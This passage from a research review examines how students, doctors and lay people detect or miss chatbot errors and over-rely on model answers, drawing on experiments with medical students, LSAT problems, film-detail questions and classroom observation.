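The engineering survey probably made errors easier to catch than the other two studies did. Its problems came from standard tests of basic concepts. The researchers asked students how confident they were at detecting AI errors, so students had reason to expect some. Students also only had to answer yes or no, so random guessing would have caught half the errors. The business students had to identify what was false, and the statistics learners had to suspect an error while they were busy with something else.

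Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions and 26 on electricity and magnetism, 100 times each. It was right 76% of the time on mechanics and 57% on electricity and magnetism. On the two questions that produced the survey's wrong solutions, it chose the same wrong option in most attempts, so a student who asked again would usually have got the same answer.

An older experiment on programming fell between these extremes. As Deutsch and Oca recount, Kabir and colleagues (2024) showed people ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. More than half of the answers were wrong, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct ones by human programmers because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional. Current models write far better code, so the share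 of wrong answers is out of date, but people may still prefer polished explanations.

### Medical students, and the lack of exam questions

None of these experiments used questions from a professional exam. Experiments that show law or accountancy students a model's wrong answers to real exam questions are hard to find, and medicine has only a few similar ones.

The most relevant experiment is a randomized trial by Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. In it, 111 medical students early in their training were randomly assigned to make diagnoses with misleading AI explanations, correct ones or none. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy. Correct explanations did not significantly improve it, although a modest benefit could easily go undetected with around 37 students in each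 group.

According to a summary of the trial by EndoAI (2026), 70% of the wrong answers in the misleading group were the specific option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations and 30% in the group with correct ones. The misleading explanations therefore led students to a particular wrong option. If they had only confused students, the mistakes would have been spread over the wrong options much as they were in the other groups. The 70% is a share of wrong answers, not of all answers, so it is not a rate of over-reliance.

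Some explanations were much more persuasive than others. On the highly persuasive items, 82% of students who saw an explanation chose the wrong answer it promoted, compared with 18% of those who saw none. If the researchers classed items as persuasive because so many students chose the wrong answer, the 82% shows how large the effect can be, not its typical size.

Misleading explanations also left students about equally confident in their diagnoses whether they were right or wrong, whereas students who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right. Students normally use such differences in confidence to decide which topics to revise, so confidence would not have helped those who read misleading explanations make that decision.

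### Which errors learners catch

Suppose a student who has just started statistics asks a chatbot to calculate a variance, and it answers −4. She can see that something is wrong because she knows that a variance is an average of squared numbers, which can't be negative. She then asks what a p-value of 0.03 means, and the chatbot explains that there is a 3% chance that the treatment has no effect. This is a common misconception; a p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if the treatment has no effect. But she has never met a p-value before, the explanation is clear, and nothing she knows contradicts it.

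Many of the missed errors in the Stevens study seem to have been of this second type. Stevens News reports that some participants checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This strategy works for the variance but not for the p-value, and it is least effective for people who know little about the topic. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when a topic was new to them.

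Students' own descriptions of how they recognize errors fit this account. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), slightly less than half of the students' comments mentioned answers that were inconsistent, illogical or unexpected. One student recognized an error "when the answer is illogical and clearly incorrect", but this doesn't help with wrong answers that look plausible. Nearly a fifth of the comments mentioned answers that were irrelevant, too general, too detailed or too long. By contrast, the lay people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments tended to take length as a sign of quality.

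*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* analyses GPT-4's feedback on a mock statistics exam in Munich. It distinguishes errors that students can spot easily from convincing wrong explanations, and gives an idea of how often learners might meet either. Seventy students on an introductory course answered up to 38 exercises from a previous year's exam, and GPT-4 commented on each answer. Although the platform supplied the correct solution and the marking guidelines each time, about 7% of the 2,389 comments contained an error, an average of two or three per student.

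Two of the researchers checked the comments for errors, including anything likely to mislead or confuse a beginner. The platform instructed GPT-4 to "consistently use positive, motivating language", so students could not expect the tone to change when a comment was wrong.

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a study of 142 trainee general practitioners, divided ChatGPT-4o's errors into right answers with flawed explanations, wrong answers with explanations that contradict the facts, and wrong answers with correct explanations. A careful reader who doesn't know much medicine may still notice that a correct explanation doesn't lead to the answer given. A flawed explanation of a right answer is harder to catch, because a learner who looks up the answer will find that it is correct and may trust the explanation more.

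Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that learners were better at detecting logical fallacies when the chatbot wrote less. Learners can find a fallacy by following the argument, which is easier when the answer is short. But shorter answers did not lead them to use other resources more, and learners usually need another source to recognize a false statement about an unfamiliar concept. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, notes that users may accept fluent errors because they lack the time and expertise to verify them.

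Tiffany Li suggests that teachers wait to introduce chatbots until students know the basics of a concept and are preparing for a test. Students could then compare the chatbot's explanation with what they had already learned. The larger drop in scores among participants with little prior knowledge supports this advice, though the study did not test it. The advice would not help people who study alone with a chatbot because they have no teacher.

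### When the right answer looks wrong

People who compare an answer with their existing beliefs can also reject right answers, if those beliefs are wrong. Valetopoulou, Williams and Marcus (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence improve medicine’s uncomfortable relationship with Maths?*, tested this with a question that doctors have been getting wrong since 1978: if a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, what is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease?

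If the test finds every real case, testing 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 1 in 51 (2%) chance of having the disease. Only ten of 60 participants at a British hospital (20 senior doctors, 20 junior doctors and 20 final-year medical students) got this right, and 34 answered 95%. Most of the participants were therefore non-experts on this question.

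The researchers then showed everyone a correct, step-by-step answer from GPT-3.5. Thirty-six people changed their answer, 30 of them to the right one. Median confidence rose from 2 ("slightly confident") to 4 ("fairly confident") on a five-point scale.

The paper compares 17% correct without AI with 83% correct with it, but the first figure covers all 60 participants and the second covers only those who changed their answer. Even if all ten people who were right at first stayed right, only 40 of the 60 would have ended up with the correct answer. At least a third of the participants therefore read a correct solution and still gave a wrong answer. Relative AI reliance, as Schemmer and colleagues define it, was at most 60% (30 of the 50 people who were wrong at first). Some people may have rejected the correct answer, 2%, because it looked absurdly low.

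On balance, the advice helped a great deal. It's less clear what the participants learned, because there was no wrong answer for comparison. Participants would have switched to 2% and become more confident whether they understood the calculation or merely trusted ChatGPT. Valetopoulou and colleagues raise this problem. Giving a second group a fluent argument for 95% would have helped to distinguish understanding from trust.

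### Teaching learners about model errors

Many students already know that models make mistakes before a school or university teaches them this. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Grace Li, Liu and colleagues studied 19 high-school students on a summer course at an American university in June 2025. Before the lesson on errors, every student said they understood well that models can be inaccurate. Few could explain in any depth how or why this happens, and those who understood it better were not consistently more careful.

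The lesson lasted two and a half hours. It explained that a model's training data ends at a certain date, that models tend to agree with the user, and that a model can produce a plausible title for an article that doesn't exist. Students also learned about models that search the web and about checking answers against other sources. Before and after the lesson, they did two tasks while the researchers recorded how they used the model. One was to answer four questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had performed in Chicago on her latest tour. The other was to find ten links to support their side of a debate.

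Students knew more about model errors after the lesson. They were also much more likely to choose a suitable tool or verify the answer on the current-events questions. Their behaviour hardly changed when they searched for links, although invented sources had been one of the lesson's main topics. Grace Li and colleagues compare the students with people who value their privacy online but do little to protect it. The study is small, and most of the students had already taken a computing course. Neither task required students to judge an explanation of an unfamiliar concept, so the improvement on current events doesn't show that such a lesson would help with the p-value.

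A standard warning is easier to give than a lesson but may have even less effect. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students received feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, on their diagnoses. Warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong made no meaningful difference to what the students did. The researchers measured the "weight of advice", which is usually the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. A score of zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it completely. The students' scores were already well below the average in earlier research on advice, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that a warning has little effect once trust is that low. It might have more effect on students who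 trust the model as much as many of the statistics learners did.

In a 2026 experiment by Tiffany Li's team, learners were less likely to adopt wrong responses from a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer, but the effects on their learning were mixed. A warning on every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong, so learners can respond only by using all of them less. The researchers recommend making the warnings more credible and keeping learners engaged with the material when they stop using the chatbot.

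Two months after the coursework, Dang and Nguyen invited students to take a survey and told a random half that only a minority of their cohort had found the error. Only 43 students replied. According to the paper's text, the informed students were more worried about AI errors and less confident of detecting them. The published averages show the reverse, with confidence at 3.35 out of 4 among informed students and 1.69 among the others. The table's columns may be swapped, but the text and the table also give different group sizes, so the result is not usable as it stands. Both groups were equally keen on more training, at about 3.3 out of 4.

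Before the final exam, the same students received the solutions and feedback on the coursework. Innovation News Network reports that those who had missed ChatGPT's error did no worse in the exam than those who had found it. The researchers credit the feedback with closing the gap, but every student received it, so they could not compare the results with those of students who had no feedback.

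## Experiments in which people take a test with a model's help

Someone who uses a chatbot during a test has to word the question, decide whether to believe the reply and choose what, if anything, to write down. On a reasoning test, people who used GPT-4o scored well above people without help and slightly below GPT-4o alone. In a medical trial, people did no better with chatbots than without them, although the chatbots performed well alone.

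### Law school admission problems with GPT-4o

Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 US adults 20 problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students. The LSAT is not a professional exam, and the problems require reasoning but no legal knowledge. In one, participants read an argument that a lie detector is worthless when people know they are lying, then choose which of five statements its author implies.

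Each problem appeared next to a GPT-4o chat window, with a button for copying the question and its options. Participants had to send at least one message per problem and could send as many as they liked. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many problems they had got right. The researchers compared the participants' scores with those of 3,543 people who had attempted the same problems without help in an earlier study.

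A second study, with 452 people, had its own group that took the test without a model's help. It also offered participants £0.50 for accurately estimating their score, though everyone received the money.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate of own score |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with GPT-4o | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Earlier study, no help | 9.5 | – |
| Study 2, with GPT-4o | 13.3 | 17.1 |
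| Study 2, no help | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o alone, 100 attempts | 13.7 | – |

In Study 1, people with GPT-4o scored about three and a half points higher than the unaided group and overestimated their scores by about the same amount. Nobody scored above 16, so the average estimate was higher than the best actual score.

Participants overestimated GPT-4o too. After the test, they thought it would have got nearly 18 problems right by itself, about four more than it did. A few people must have entered impossible numbers above 20, but the average was also about 18 in the groups without such entries. Someone who believes that GPT-4o gets 18 problems right, and who mostly copies its answers, could reasonably expect to score about 17. Participants may therefore have misjudged the model more than themselves. Before the test, they expected to score 16, and solving 20 problems with GPT-4o raised that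 estimate slightly.

Participants' confidence in individual answers was not much help in finding the errors. It averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.62. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Most participants seem to have done little checking. They sent 11,944 messages for 4,920 attempts at a problem, or about 2.4 per attempt. According to Aalto University's press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely sent more than one per attempt. Both figures can be right if a minority sent many messages or pasted the question and the options separately. The researchers removed about three quarters of the messages because they mainly repeated the text of the problem. When describing how they had used GPT-4o, 145 participants reported relying on it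 heavily.

### Overestimation with and without the model

The study appeared in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. In Study 2, GPT-4o raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5, so people with it overestimated their scores by about as much (3.8 points) as people without it (3.9). This does not support the press coverage, which presented overestimation as an effect of AI.

Study 1 suggested a larger bias with GPT-4o, but its comparison group came from an earlier study by other researchers. The groups in Study 2 worked under the same payment rule, which makes the comparison fairer. The comparison is still imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 unaided participants, mostly for finishing too quickly, but only five of the 250 who used GPT-4o.

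GPT-4o raised people's confidence in both their right and wrong answers. In Study 2, average confidence was 86 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones with GPT-4o, compared with 78 and 73 without it. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was practically the same in both groups (0.62 and 0.61).

Without help, people who do badly on a test tend to overestimate their scores the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that it disappeared when people used GPT-4o. They based this on a statistical model that separates a bias shared by everyone from a failure to know one's own skill. Among people with GPT-4o, the shared bias was enough to explain the estimates. This may be because GPT-4o left little difference in skill to misjudge, as more than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16. Low scorers still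 overestimated more on average. In Study 1, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated by 4.5 points and the 22 highest by 1.7. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, therefore misreads the finding as meaning that low and high scorers overestimated by similar amounts.

The study's most quoted result is that people who know more about AI judge their own performance less accurately. Participants rated their own knowledge on a 31-item questionnaire, and those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more. The correlation was only about 0.2 in both studies, so technical understanding accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in overestimation. People who overrate their scores may also overrate their knowledge of AI, which could explain the correlation. The safer conclusion is that technical knowledge did not keep people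 from overestimating, which fits the mixed results of the lesson on model errors described in the previous section.

The size of the overestimate also depends on the model. If participants had used a model that solved 19 of the 20 problems and still guessed that they had scored 17, they would have underestimated their scores.

A learner also needs to know how well he would do in an exam without the chatbot. Participants in Study 1 thought they would have solved 11.6 problems alone, about two more than unaided people actually solve. Fernandes and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2024), in which ChatGPT improved students' performance in maths by 48%, but those students did 17% worse than a control group in exams. A good score with help can therefore mislead learners about whether they are ready for the exam.

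### Advice that was wrong by design

The admission test problems had no "don't know" option. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI help makes people answer questions they would otherwise leave blank. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked each participant six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

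The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model each question. The later experiments used wrong answers saved from the first. Participants saw these answers on request, except in the last experiment, where they appeared automatically. The table covers only participants who received no extra pay for accuracy.

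| Experiment | "Don't know", no AI | "Don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live model | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, saved answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3, without confidence ratings | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

The Next Web's article *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* correctly reports three results, but they come from different experiments. "Don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% (experiment 1b), accuracy fell from 27% to 9% (several experiments pooled), and confidence rose from 30% to 76% (experiment 2). In experiment 2, "don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Asking people to rate their confidence may have encouraged them to guess, which could explain the lower baseline.

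In the same experiment, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of answers right, so they had a realistic idea of how little they knew. With AI, average confidence was 76, but only 10% of answers were right. The drop in "don't know" answers can explain only a small part of this rise in confidence. Even if everyone who gave no answer had rated their confidence at zero, the people without AI who did answer would have averaged only about 36.

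People also followed the advice instead of using what they knew. Participants with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. Since the advice was almost always wrong, they must have lost at least two thirds of the right answers they would have given alone. Their relative self-reliance, as defined in the section on measurement, was at most about one third.

The advice was wrong by design, which has the advantage that following it could not raise anyone's score. But this design also caused the fall in accuracy from 27% to 9%, so the fall is not an estimate of how chatbots affect people's accuracy in general. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three got the hardest question wrong, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the others. People who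 followed one of those models would probably have scored higher than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was wrong, participants' willingness to answer can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Guo and colleagues' objection to the usual definition of over-reliance applies here too. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and someone who believes a chatbot is right about films 80% of the time acts reasonably by answering instead of leaving a blank. The experiments don't show that people should have been able to notice the errors they missed. Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open whether "don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually right.

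### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

In both sets of experiments, participants could send the model the question as written, but a person with a medical problem has to describe it first. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom to test whether people could do this. Participants received medical scenarios from a set of ten and had to identify a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice.

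Bean and colleagues found that people with a chatbot did no better than the control group, although language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. People with a chatbot also did clearly worse than the models did on their own on the same scenarios. The researchers advise the public that online searches or their own judgement will serve them better.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbot sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information.

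An invented case shows how these failures differ. A woman has been short of breath since yesterday, and one calf has been swollen since a long flight last week. Together, these symptoms suggest a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, which is an emergency. If she mentions only her breathing, the chatbot may suggest asthma or anxiety, which could be reasonable given what she wrote, and the failure is in how she asked. If she mentions the calf and the chatbot still suggests asthma, the model has failed. If the chatbot lists a clot among several possibilities and she settles on asthma because it is less alarming, the failure is in how she judged the answer.

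Researchers could measure each kind of failure by scoring the same scenario at three stages:

Loss from asking = accuracy of the model given the full scenario − accuracy of the model's answers in the conversation

Loss from judging = accuracy of the model's answers in the conversation − accuracy of the person's final answer

An answer that lists several conditions complicates the scoring, because the person still has to choose among them. The difference between the model's score alone and the person's score with the model is the sum of the two losses. Thirty conversations are enough to show that there were problems with how people asked the model, but too few to estimate how much of the total loss those problems caused.

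The copy button in the admission test study removed most of the loss that occurs when people put questions to the model in their own words. People with GPT-4o in Study 2 gained about 90% of the advantage that GPT-4o had over unaided people, while people in the medical trial gained none of the model's advantage. The way people asked their questions probably doesn't fully explain this gap. The control group in the medical trial could look things up, whereas the unaided group in the admission test study had no help. The medical trial also had no answer options to steer the conversation.

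Most of the experiments in earlier sections measure how well a reader judges a finished answer, so they miss part of the risk to lay people. They better reflect the situation of a student who pastes in an exam question. A chatbot that asked about other symptoms before suggesting a condition might reduce the accuracy lost when people ask the questions themselves. Newer models may also do better, since the three in the trial are all from 2024. Testing either possibility would require new human participants, because Bean and colleagues found that neither the usual medical tests nor simulated conversations predicted the problems that real users had.

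### When a person's checking adds accuracy

Fernandes and colleagues distinguish *augmentation*, in which a person does better with the model than without it, from *synergy*, in which the person and the model together do better than either could alone. The admission test study found augmentation but no synergy. GPT-4o averaged 13.65 by itself, while people using it averaged 12.98 in Study 1 and 13.31 in Study 2. Both differences were small but statistically significant.

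More than half of the participants in each study beat GPT-4o's average of 13.65, which Fernandes and colleagues treat as a sign of synergy in individual cases. However, scores are whole numbers, so anyone who got 14 or more beat the average. GPT-4o's own score varies between attempts, so someone who copied all its answers could easily get 14. In Study 1, 59 of the 136 people who beat the average scored exactly 14.

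Whether checking helps depends on what happens to the answers that the person overrules. Suppose a share *w* of those answers are wrong, and the person replaces a share *r* of the wrong ones with the right answer. For every 100 answers overruled, he gains 100 × *w* × *r* marks and loses 100 × (1 − *w*). He comes out ahead only if:

*r* > (1 − *w*) ÷ *w*

| Share of overruled answers that were wrong | Share of those he must correct to break even |
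|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 11% |

If fewer than half of the model's answers that a test-taker overrules are wrong, checking lowers his score even if he corrects every wrong one. On a question with four options, a random replacement for a wrong answer is right a third of the time, so someone who can spot errors but not correct them needs at least three quarters of the answers he overrules to be wrong to avoid lowering his score. The lay people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments came close to breaking even but fell short, correcting about 54% of the wrong answers they overruled when they needed to correct 64%.

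As the section on measurement showed, a reader's doubts are justified less often when the model is more accurate. GPT-4o got 68% of the admission test problems right. At that accuracy, most of a person's doubts are justified only if their error detection rate is more than 2.1 times their false alarm rate. With a model that is 95% accurate, it must be more than 19 times as high. The engineering students in the previous section detected 92% of errors with a false alarm rate of 21%, a ratio of about 4.4. At those rates, their checking could have raised the score of a model like GPT-4o, but it would have lowered the score of the 95% accurate model by at least 15 points.

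This agrees with Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) survey of earlier experiments, as Fernandes and colleagues summarise it. In that survey, adding an AI improved performance when the people were better than the AI, but teams did less well as the AI became more powerful. A non-expert who can only accept or replace an answer will usually score best by following a strong model. If they can look the answer up, doubting a correct answer wastes only a few minutes.

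### Paying for accuracy, answering first and explaining

The remedies tested in these experiments try to change what people do with a model's answer, whereas matching the model's wording to its confidence changes the answer itself. The simplest remedy is to pay people for being right. In their last three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants $0.10 for each right answer, took away $0.10 for each wrong one and paid nothing for a blank. People should then answer only if they have more than a 50% chance of being right, by the rule in the section on measurement.

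| Experiment | "Don't know" with AI, unpaid → paid | Right with AI, unpaid → paid | Average result when paid, no AI | Average result when paid, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, rule explained once | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% | −$0.08 | −$0.38 |
| 3, reminder at each question | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% | −$0.03 | −$0.36 |
| 4, reminder and automatic advice | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% | −$0.04 | −$0.39 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.)

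Pay made people somewhat more careful. Those who could choose whether to see the AI's advice asked for it less often when paid (in experiment 3, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3) and got more answers right. This suggests some could have done better without pay but had little reason to try. Even with pay, people with AI lost well over half of the $0.60 at stake, all of which they could have kept by leaving every question blank. The researchers had predicted that pay would increase "don't know" answers less when AI was available, but found no significant difference. The sums were small compared with what a student could lose in a real exam.

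In the admission test study, the pay instead rewarded participants for accurately estimating their own scores. People using GPT-4o overestimated their scores by 3.8 points with this incentive in Study 2 and by 3.5 points without it in the first study. The money did not appear to help, though everyone in Study 2 was offered it, so the comparison is between two separate groups of volunteers.

Another proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Most of the reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed already work this way, so there are few experiments without this step to compare them with. In Study 1 of the admission test research, 53 people described using GPT-4o only to check answers they had worked out themselves. The published table lists their average score as 10.5, which doesn't fit the overall average, and two of its rows may have been swapped.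 If so, they averaged 13.3, against 13.0 for those who relied on GPT-4o heavily. Neither figure suggests a large benefit, though these people chose their own method and may have differed from the others in ability.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, came closer to an experimental test. They gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems, chosen so that the models got only five right. One group saw only the model's answer, and another saw a summary of its reasoning and the answer. A third group read the full reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer, a step meant to encourage them to form their own tentative answer.

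People who saw the summary scored about the same as those who saw only the answer, but they trusted the model more and found it more pleasant to use. Those who saw the full reasoning with the answer hidden scored worse than the answer-only group and overestimated their scores the most. All three groups overestimated their scores substantially, partly because most people expect a model to be right much more than half the time.

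This is evidence against showing people the model's reasoning to help them judge it. It is weaker evidence about answering first, because by the time participants reached the button, they had read an argument that would often have given the answer away, and nothing required them to write down their own answer. The third group also used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two used GPT-5. Both models chose the same answers on these problems, but their reasoning may have differed in clarity as well as length. *Explaining Too Much?* recommends asking for the user's own reasoning before showing anything from the model, which would be a better test of answering first.

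Several people have suggested making users explain an answer before they submit it. Daniela da Silva Fernandes, the lead author of the admission test study, proposes in Aalto University's press release that the chatbot could ask users to explain their reasoning further. Boyes (2025) lists a short "explain-back" task among the design ideas that follow from the study. None of the experiments described here tested this idea.

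Explaining an answer might reveal that the user pasted it in without reading it, but is less likely to reveal that the answer is wrong if the reasoning is coherent. The accountancy learner in the first section could explain how the model got from $45,000 to $18,000, and might be more convinced of the answer afterwards.

Robin Welsch, another co-author of the study, suggests encouraging or requiring several messages per question so that users get more feedback. That could help if they ask about a particular step or the options they rejected. If they only repeat the question, they may get the same wrong answer, as GPT-5.1's repeated mistakes in the engineering study suggest.

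## Observation and surveys of students who use models

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly chose the questions and often made sure many answers were wrong. Students who use a chatbot for coursework choose their own questions, and they tend to ask about what they know least. In surveys, most students say they trust the answers and many say they check them, but researchers who watched students in class rarely saw them check.

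### A classroom in Leicester

Taylor, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Classroom*, observed second-year students at the University of Leicester, nearly all studying medicine, between January and March 2024. After a lecture, the students split into groups of up to eight and spent two hours answering workbook questions about clinical cases. They could use their lecture slides, the internet and a chatbot. A medically trained tutor reviewed all the answers before the students could leave.

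Two researchers attended each of the seven sessions, three on neurology and four on pharmacology. They took notes, collected 114 screenshots of ChatGPT conversations and held four focus groups. Forty-five of the 56 students in the classes took part. Most used GPT-3.5, which makes more errors than current models.

In one case, ChatGPT made the plausible but wrong claim that the binding of protamine, a drug doctors use to reverse the blood thinner heparin, was reversible. The error was noticed only because the lecture had covered the correct mechanism. Otherwise, it could easily have gone into a student's workbook, leaving the tutor to catch it. More often, ChatGPT's answers were incomplete. Omissions may be even harder for a learner to notice, because everything in the answer can be true.

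The students knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but the researchers rarely saw them check its answers against another source. Many wanted to finish the workbook quickly, and pasting in the questions made that easy. One student had stopped checking because the answers matched the slides "pretty much every time". Those matches were weak evidence that ChatGPT would be right on questions the slides didn't cover.

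The researchers also wrote a prompt telling ChatGPT to act as a tutor and avoid giving direct answers, but most students didn't use it. None watched the researchers' video on how to use chatbots well.

### Asking about what they don't know

In every group, students used ChatGPT mainly when they were stuck. One described turning to it while revising alone, after going through all the slides without finding the answer.

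A student in that position knows little that could contradict a wrong answer and has already tried the most obvious source for checking it. The model may also be less reliable on such questions. In the German flashcard study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less accurate on the questions doctors considered hardest.

Suppose a workbook has 80 questions on topics a student knows fairly well and 20 on topics that are new to her. The model gets 5% of the familiar questions wrong and 10% of the unfamiliar ones. She notices half of its errors on familiar topics and a tenth of those on unfamiliar topics.

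| What she asks about | Wrong answers | Errors she notices | Detection rate | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 6 | 2.2 | 37% | 3.8 |
| Only the 20 unfamiliar ones | 2 | 0.2 | 10% | 1.8 |

Her detection rate falls from 37% to 10%, although she is just as able to spot errors on any given topic. She also misses fewer errors in total because she asks fewer questions, so a low detection rate alone is not a reason to use the model for everything. But an experiment that gives learners questions on familiar topics may overestimate the share of errors they would catch when studying on their own. For instance, the engineering students who rejected 92% of wrong solutions had all taken or were taking a course in the subject.

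### Classmates and tutors

Most of the experiments tested people alone, whereas the Leicester students had classmates and a tutor to help them catch errors. Groups that were used to working together usually tried to answer a question themselves before, or instead of, consulting ChatGPT. When they used it, they often debated its answer. Less collaborative groups turned to it sooner and often accepted what it wrote without discussion.

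Students checked answers on their own initiative mainly through these debates. Collaboration itself may not have caused the debates, since students who enjoy discussing a problem may also be more interested in getting it right. The tutor's review gave every group another chance to catch errors, and may have made students feel less need to check answers themselves.

Many students, including some from the collaborative groups, relied on ChatGPT when they studied alone, with no classmates or tutor to correct its errors. Like Tiffany Li, Taylor and colleagues suggest that students wait before using the chatbot. They propose starting class sessions without one and having students use it later to fill gaps in their knowledge and check their understanding.

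The students may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. Some of the researchers were also their tutors, and they had encouraged the class to try a chatbot in the first session. Their encouragement could have increased ChatGPT use, and having a tutor take notes could have made students more careful than usual.

### Use before exams

Students seem to use chatbots most when they are preparing for exams. For *Perceptions and attitudes of medical students toward AI in anatomy learning*, Hoja, Mistareehi and colleagues (2026) surveyed second- and third-year medical students at a Jordanian university between December 2025 and March 2026. Of the 300 respondents who used AI to study anatomy, 96% did so while revising for exams, compared with 20% during classes or laboratory sessions. An earlier survey of 84 medical students in Marburg, *Perceptions, Usage, and Educational Impact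 of ChatGPT Among Medical Students in Germany*, also found that ChatGPT use was significantly higher in exam periods.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* (Park, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey from Illinois, which 36 medical students and 13 resident doctors answered between February and May 2025. Ten of the first- and second-year students used AI to answer questions while studying for the US medical licensing exam. The survey did not measure how many wrong answers the AI gave them. All these figures come from medicine, and candidates for bar or accountancy exams may study differently.

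### Trust among students and doctors

In the Jordanian survey, 68% of the students who used AI mostly trusted its information on anatomy, and another 13% trusted it completely. Only 27% of the invited students replied, and the results exclude anyone who did not use AI for anatomy.

Xu, Speakman and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, asked American medical students, "how would you rate the accuracy of the information given?" Of 157 ChatGPT users who answered between August and December 2024, 62% chose "accurate" and 13% "very accurate". But the survey defined "accurate" as giving correct information more often than incorrect information. A student who thought ChatGPT was right 60% of the time could therefore choose it without much trust in any particular answer. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of students at the participating schools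 responded.

Students appear more sceptical in other surveys, partly because the questions were different. In *Saudi Medical Students' Perceptions and Attitudes of Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of 1,039 students named distrust of the output's reliability as a concern. In *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, also from Saudi Arabia, 72% said they would not blindly trust a model's information. A student could easily give that answer and also say, as most of the Jordanian students did, that they mostly trust it.

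Such figures can be hard to interpret. An older Pakistani survey of 200 students, *Exploring the Ethical Implications of ChatGPT in Medical Education* (Abdullah, Naeem and colleagues, 2024), found that 95% called ChatGPT's information accurate. It also gives a figure of 80%, described in one place as the share who trusted ChatGPT's medical information and in another as the share who found that information accurate only in some cases.

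Doctors appear somewhat more cautious than students. In *Using ChatGPT for Clinical Practice and Medical Education* (2023), Tangadulrat, Sono and Tangtrakulwanich showed 124 medical students and 115 doctors at a Thai teaching hospital the same GPT-3.5 answer about treating knee osteoarthritis. Afterwards, 68% of the students and 42% of the doctors were positive about using ChatGPT in clinical practice, but the groups did not differ significantly in how valid they considered the answer. The doctors' objections were often about its usefulness, for example that the treatment plan was not adapted to the patient.

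A newer survey, *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema* (2026), asked directly about trust in ChatGPT's responses, but it included only doctors and no students. On average, 33 resident doctors, who were still training in a specialty, rated their trust at 6.5, while 24 board-certified doctors rated theirs at 5.4.

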